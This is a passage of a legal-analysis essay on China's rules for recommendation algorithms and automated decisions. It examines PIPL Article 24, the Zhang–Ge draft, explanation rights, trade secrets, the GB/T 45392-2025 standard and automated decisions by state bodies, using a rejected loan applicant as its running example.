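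The 45% figure calls for some caution because it is self-reported, and people who answer a long questionnaire about algorithms probably care about them more than most. Xu and Cheng argue that the sample is diverse enough and that a low response rate doesn't by itself create bias. That is true, but it hardly makes the figure a national estimate. As they acknowledge, the survey also took place just before the Recommendation Provisions came into force, so it can't show whether the new switch under Article 17 worked.

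Xu and Cheng call the gap between worry and behaviour an "algorithm paradox" and discuss two main explanations for it. One is that companies steer people through default settings, obscure language and misleading menus. The other is that people weigh their privacy against convenience and decide that the recommendations are worth it. A better switch would help the shopper if she keeps the shoe advertisements because she can't find the current one, but it would change nothing if she keeps them because the rest of her feed is good. The survey gives some support to both explanations, since 56% of respondents were unsure whether companies used algorithms at all and 40% found recommendations a useful way to get information.

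### Does an exit matter if few people use it?

Toner wrote that the only real option for users of a service like Douyin would probably be to turn off personalisation entirely. She doubted many would, because recommendations are what makes the app enjoyable.

Xu and Cheng see more value in the right to refuse in Article 24. They say it lets users who suspect unfair pricing opt out at any time, and so encourages them to challenge unreasonable recommendations. In their survey, 55% said they would use a company's products less, or stop for a while, if they noticed that it charged them a different price. But that would mean taking business away from the company, which costs it far more than a changed setting does.

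The argument could still work for the setting alone. A site can usually charge more for a targeted advertisement, so it loses money on each user who turns personalisation off and has some reason to keep its recommendations tolerable. But it can also discourage users from turning personalisation off by making the untargeted feed dull, which looks a lot like what Xiong experienced on Zhihu. As long as no rule sets a minimum quality for the untargeted feed, the setting probably puts only weak pressure on platforms.

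Requiring an off switch has a more modest benefit however many people use it, because an inspector can open an app and see within minutes whether the switch exists. The inspector would find it much harder to establish from outside whether the feed treats its users fairly. A duty this easy to check suits a regulator that examines 20,000 apps in one campaign, though the check won't reveal a feed that shrinks to three new items a day once personalisation is turned off.

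Xiong would reverse the default and require platforms to get users' express permission before personalising anything. This would help people who never open the settings menu. But everyone might accept the permission pop-up just to get to the videos, as many Europeans do with cookie notices.

Ding would keep the right to refuse but require companies to do more themselves. Whether or not anyone had objected, they would have to keep profiles secure and avoid using sensitive information to choose what they push to users. The restriction on sensitive information would do little for the shopper, because shoes are not a sensitive subject, but it would do more for someone who had searched for a medicine and never found the setting to turn recommendations off.

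## Explaining and refusing automated decisions on credit, insurance and jobs

Suppose a woman applies for a loan of 50,000 yuan through a lender's app. She enters her salary and employer and lets the app read her bank account. A program gives her a score of 580, twenty points below the lender's cut-off, and within seconds the app tells her that she "did not pass the comprehensive assessment". She wants to know why and wants a person to look at her application.

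### Consent before the decision

Article 39 of the Zhang–Ge draft would require a lender to explain the purpose, scope and content of its processing and get the applicant's consent before scoring them. An applicant who has not consented could demand manual intervention or refuse to be bound by the decision, unless a law or administrative regulation provides otherwise. The company would also need consent or a legal basis to collect sensitive information for automated analysis, which matters most to insurers that want medical records.

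On the plain wording of Article 39, only someone who has not consented can demand a human. Most people who want a loan will tap "agree", so they will not have this right if they are rejected. They have no right to reasons either, because the lender gives its explanation before the decision. At that point it can describe the program in general, but it can't explain why a particular applicant scored 580.

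Article 33 of the draft helps her a little. Consent is invalid if the company has in practice removed her ability to refuse, or if it makes consent a condition of the contract and then processes more data than the contract requires. A lender that also insisted on reading her phone contacts would probably fail this test. A lender could argue that it needs to score applicants to lend safely, but it would have to explain why a program must do the scoring, since banks lent without one for a long time.

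### Reasons after the decision

The third paragraph of Article 24 gives a rejected applicant the right to an explanation and the right to refuse a purely automated decision if the rejection has a major effect on her. She keeps both rights even if she tapped "agree".

The lender may not need the applicant's consent. Article 13 of the PIPL allows processing without consent when it is necessary to conclude a contract with the person, or to manage staff under lawful workplace rules and collective agreements. An employer might therefore use a program to rank its staff for promotion without asking for their consent, though Zhang and Ge would probably have required it to ask. The staff could still demand an explanation.

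The consent rule for sensitive information is less clear. Article 28 classifies financial accounts and medical information as sensitive, and Article 29 requires separate consent for processing them. Yet Article 13 waives consent where one of its other grounds for processing applies, even if another provision of the PIPL requires it. The lender could argue that this waiver also applies to her bank account information.

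Wang Menglu (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Decision-Making in China*, compares Article 24 with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, with exceptions for contractual necessity, legal authorisation and explicit consent. Article 24 has none of these exceptions, and Wang Menglu worries that this could place a heavy burden on companies. However, Article 24 also does not mention the rights to human intervention, to express a view and to contest the decision, which the GDPR gives people when a decision relies on the contract or consent exception.

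The applicant can object to the program deciding alone, but Article 24 does not expressly require the lender to have a person decide instead. A lender with no loan officers might close her file. 光明网's public education piece *打破"算法黑箱",让透明守护公平* (September 2026) describes the right as including human review where necessary. That goes beyond the text, but it is a sensible reading, because a right to refuse a rejection does little for the applicant if nobody then reconsiders her application. The "manual intervention" in Zhang and Ge's draft is clearer on this point, though they give it only to people who have not consented.

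### What counts as a "major effect"

Zhang's reading of "major effect" is unknown, but Article 39 of his draft with Ge covers matters that either affect a person's lawful rights and interests or have a major influence on the person. Under the first test, a rejected borrower would not have to argue about how serious the effect was.

Niu Binbin and Chen Yongbo (2024), in *自动化决策权利对抗体系的完善*, read the phrase in Article 24 narrowly, to mean a substantive negative effect on a person's rights and duties. A higher interest rate on a borrower's existing loan would qualify. A rejected loan application is harder to include, because the applicant had no right to the loan and her legal position has not changed. Taken strictly, this reading could exclude most refusals of credit, insurance or a job, which are the cases Zhang and Ge named.

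The wording of Article 24 favours a broader reading because it refers to "rights and interests" (权益), and access to credit is surely an interest even if nobody has a right to a particular loan. Wang Menglu notes that the GDPR's preamble also gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Chinese courts need not follow it, but the drafters of the PIPL drew on EU rules.

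Even a broad reading needs some limit. Losing a 50,000-yuan loan for medical treatment is different from losing a 300-yuan credit line in a shopping app. A court could reasonably consider the amount, its purpose and whether the applicant could borrow elsewhere. An applicant rejected because of a score that all lenders use is much worse off than one who can try another lender.

### When a clerk approves the score

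If the lender adds a clerk who sees the score and presses "confirm", the lender would still need consent under the Zhang–Ge draft, because it obtained the applicant's information for an automated analysis that feeds into a credit decision. The clerk's confirmation might count as manual intervention, though, since Zhang and Ge do not specify how much a person must do.

Under Article 24, the lender could reply that it did not decide "solely" by automated means. This argument is weak if the clerk handles 400 applications in an eight-hour day, which leaves 72 seconds for each, and has never overturned a score. Wang Menglu recommends that reviewers have the capacity and authority to change the decision, which would be a good test of whether the clerk's involvement counts as human review. A court could check what the clerk saw, how long the review took and how often clerks disagreed with the program,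 but the lender holds all this evidence.

The clerk's involvement should be less likely to defeat the right to an explanation, because "solely" limits only the right to refuse. To avoid giving an explanation, the lender would have to argue that the clerk decided independently of the score, which is hard to maintain if the clerk saw nothing else.

Wu Yuyang (2024), in *歐洲法院針對「一般資料保護規則」中「自動化決策」適用範圍之解釋*, reports that the EU's Court of Justice, in a case about credit agencies, broadened "automated decision-making" so that firms supplying important automated support for a decision can fall within the GDPR's restriction. On that approach, the score can itself be the decision, and having a clerk who relies heavily on it would not exempt the lender. No Chinese authority appears to have adopted this reading of Article 24.

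### What a useful explanation contains

"Your overall score was too low" is an explanation of a sort, but she can't do anything with it. Article 24 sets no standard for the content. An Jincheng (2023), in *算法透明层次论*, distinguishes between explaining how a model works overall and explaining one person's result. He thinks a company should normally be able to refuse requests for the overall workings, with reasons, but should have to answer questions such as these:

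- Why did I get this result?
- What would I have to change to get a different one?
- What do people similar to me look like in the system?
- Is my case so unusual that the program can't judge it accurately?

A company can answer the question about change with a counterfactual explanation. It alters one input slightly, runs the program again and sees whether the result changes. The lender might rerun the program with her card debt at 12,000 yuan instead of 20,000 and find that her score rises to 603. It can then tell her that paying off 8,000 yuan would probably have got her the loan, without revealing its formula.

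But several changes could have the same effect, and the lender chooses which one to report. It might mention the applicant's debt and leave out that a different home address would also have raised her score above 600. A good explanation would therefore list the factors that mattered most as well as one way to pass.

Some programs are also easier to explain than others. An counts logistic regression and simple decision trees as models that people can follow directly. For deep neural networks, developers often build a simpler model that behaves similarly near the case in question and explain that one. The applicant would then receive an explanation of the simpler model, which may be good enough to guide her but is weaker evidence of what the original program did.

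Other PIPL rights may be more useful to her than the explanation. Under Articles 45 and 46 she can ask for a copy of her data and have errors corrected, whether or not the rejection had a major effect. If the lender's file still shows a debt she repaid last year, correcting it might solve the problem. Such errors are plausible, since Wang Menglu reports that regulators fined 21 Chinese banking institutions a total of 87.6 million yuan in the first quarter of 2022 over data governance and reporting faults. Article 48 also lets her ask the lender to explain its rules for processing personal information.

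### What the Recommendation Provisions add

The Recommendation Provisions probably do not cover the lender's own scoring model, but they matter if the borrower found the loan on a platform that ranks offers from several lenders. Article 16 requires the platform to tell users conspicuously that it uses recommendation algorithms and to publish their basic principles, purposes and main operating mechanisms in a suitable way. Article 17 requires it to give an explanation and take responsibility when its algorithm has a major effect on a user's rights and interests.

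Under Article 16, she would learn that the platform ranks loans by, say, interest rate and likelihood of approval, but not why a particular bank never appeared in her list. She might learn that under Article 17, but that article doesn't define "major" either.

Article 12, as An quotes it, only "encourages" (鼓励) providers to make their rules for searching, ranking and pushing content more transparent, although Wang Menglu describes it as requiring them to disclose those rules. An notes that the provision was mandatory in the consultation draft. He also registered with the CAC's algorithm filing system and found that the fields for the model and its training data were optional. The public filings are therefore unlikely to help a rejected borrower much.

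### Trade secrets

A lender has some good reasons not to publish its whole model. Wang Menglu points out that competitors could copy it and that applicants who knew the weights could adjust their answers to pass. Disclosure could also expose other people's data or help attackers.

The worry about gaming depends on what the program measures. An applicant can improve a score based on repaying debts on time only by doing so, which the lender should welcome, whereas she could improve a score based on owning an expensive phone by borrowing one. Lenders that rely on such indirect signals have more to lose from explaining their decisions, but their applicants also have more reason to want an explanation.

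Article 24 does not mention trade secrets. An would let companies withhold technical details if they give a proper reason, and let a court settle any dispute. He compares this to a shareholder's request to see a company's books, which the company must answer within 15 days, justifying any refusal. He would still require companies to disclose who controls the algorithm and how it affects people.

The EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach on 27 February 2025, after an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The explanation must allow the person to understand and challenge the decision, according to IDPC's *European Court rules that a data subject is entitled to an explanation* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection regulator. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* adds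 that the scoring company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides. The ruling is not binding in China, but it would suit Article 24 well because it would give applicants usable reasons without revealing the formula to competitors.

### Checking the program beforehand

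Article 27 of the Zhang–Ge draft would require a risk assessment before any automated decision-making begins, whereas an explanation helps one applicant at a time, and only after the program has rejected her. The company or government department would have to consider the risk of personal information being leaked, damaged, distorted or abused, and propose ways to prevent this. It would also have to keep checking for risks against the original assessment once the program was running.

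Articles 55 and 56 of the PIPL also require a prior assessment, but a broader one. The lender must consider whether its purpose and methods are lawful, legitimate and necessary, how the processing affects people's rights and interests, and whether its safeguards are effective and match the risk. It must keep the report and a record of the processing for at least three years.

Wang Menglu warns that programs can misjudge people who do little online because the training data contain few people like them. A program could reject such borrowers too often even if the data were secure. Such rejections fit easily under "effect on rights and interests" in Article 56, but they fit Article 27 of the draft only if "abuse" is read broadly.

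Zhang and Ge are more explicit than the PIPL about rechecking a program after launch. A program that was fair in its first year can become unfair as its borrowers change. The PIPL requires records and, under Article 54, regular compliance audits, but Article 56 does not expressly require the lender to revisit its original assessment. The PIPL also does not require the lender to publish the assessment report or show it to the applicant, although regulators can inspect it.

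### The 2025 national standard

More detailed guidance is in *GB/T 45392-2025* (2025), a national standard on automated decisions based on personal information, which took effect on 1 October 2025. MLex's *China sets security standards for automated decision-making using personal data* (2025) lists general security requirements, then requirements for algorithms, for "feature generation" and for the decision itself. Feature generation means turning raw data, such as a list of bank payments, into the factors that a program uses, such as how regularly someone saves.

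The standard also has special requirements for loan approvals, education and employment, two of which match Zhang and Ge's examples. MLex does not list insurance among the special cases, so insurers would presumably follow the general requirements. Mok (2023), in *Secretariat of the National Information Security Standardization Technical Committee, Information Security Technology*, reports that a consultation draft of August 2023 included guidelines on telling people about automated processing.

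The "T" in "GB/T" means that a standard is recommended, not mandatory. Morgan Lewis' *China's New Standard on Sensitive Personal Information Goes Into Effect November 1* (2025) makes this point about a related standard with the same prefix. A lender that ignores the standard does not break the law for that reason alone.

The standard could still matter in court. Zhou, Meng and Li (2025), in *Judicial Application of Technical Standards in Personal Information Protection Cases*, studied how Chinese courts use technical standards and recommend that judges first find the legal rule and then connect the standard to it. In the rejected borrower's case, the rule would be Article 24, and the standard could help a judge decide what a careful lender would have done.

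### Taking the lender to court

If the lender ignores her request, Article 50 of the PIPL requires it to give reasons and lets her sue. On 19 August 2021, the day before the law passed, the legislature's Constitution and Law Committee proposed adding the right to sue.

Decided cases on the right to an explanation are hard to find, and none in open sources concerns a loan, an insurance policy or a job. The closest example is a Nanjing lawyer's lawsuit to make the shopping platform Pinduoduo disclose the algorithm behind a promotion in which users recruit friends to "cut" the price of a product. An reports that the case was tried at first instance on 17 January 2022 but does not give the result. The lawyer also asked for much more than the borrower needs, since she wants only the reasons for one result.

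Liu Binhua and Zhao Chenchen (2024), in *算法解释规则的司法续造与审查*, propose a test for such cases. Both work at the Changning District People's Court in Shanghai, and they consider the third paragraph of Article 24 too vague to guide judges as it stands. Their test has four parts, which would apply to the loan roughly as follows:

- **Major effect.** The court would examine what this kind of rejection means for this kind of applicant.
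- **Content.** It would check whether the requested explanation is lawful and reasonable and where its limits lie. Her main reasons for failing would probably pass, while the source code probably would not.
- **Standard.** It would decide how detailed the explanation must be in the circumstances. A large loan would presumably call for more than a small credit line.
- **Liability.** It would turn to ordinary civil liability if the lender had failed in its duty.

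The test gives judges a sensible order of work, but it leaves the hardest judgment, what counts as major, to each court. An order to explain would probably help the borrower more than damages. Even with the PIPL's presumption of fault, she would have to show what loss the missing explanation caused her, and she may not have qualified for the loan anyway.

### When the decision-maker is a state body

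Suppose she instead applies to a city housing office for a rent subsidy, and its program rejects her application. Article 39 of the Zhang–Ge draft would not help her, because it covers only companies. She could ask the office about her data and have mistakes corrected, but the chapter on government departments gives her no right to a human decision.

Wang Xixin (2026), in *China*, argues convincingly that Article 24 does apply to the housing office. Article 33 extends the PIPL to state organs subject to some special rules, and he points out that none of those rules concerns automated decisions. State organs therefore have the same duties under Article 24 as companies. Article 73 defines "automated decision-making" for the whole PIPL, although Wang Xixin writes that Article 24 leaves the term undefined. Chinese legislation does lack a definition of an automated *administrative* decision.

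Enforcement is weaker against a government body than against a company. The fines a lender faces do not suit a housing office. Under Article 68, a superior body or the regulator instead orders corrections and disciplines the officials responsible. According to Wang Xixin, no citizen has yet sued the government over an automated administrative decision.

An proposes a stronger remedy: courts should be able to revoke a decision for a serious procedural defect if the agency used an algorithm without telling people. The person affected could then ask for a human decision or a more transparent program. This would help the housing applicant much more than disciplining an official.

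Article 24's lack of exceptions could also cause problems for the state. If a tax office used a program to choose whom to audit, the people hiding the most from it would have the strongest reason to refuse the automated decision. *智能行政中自动化决策拒绝权的证成与适用* (2025) finds the right of refusal too inflexible for public administration and proposes an approach between a general ban on automated decisions and a purely individual right. It also proposes applying the right more widely and defining "major effect" more clearly.

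Human involvement does not always protect people, however. Wang Xixin's main example of public accountability is a 2022 scandal in Henan province. People there were planning to protest over a banking fraud, and local authorities turned their COVID-19 health codes red, which restricted their movement. After a public outcry, a few low-ranking officials were demoted. A right to refuse decisions made by automated means alone would hardly have helped the protesters, because officials deliberately intervened. Article 34 of the PIPL fits the case better, since it forbids state organs from processing personal information beyond what their statutory duties require.
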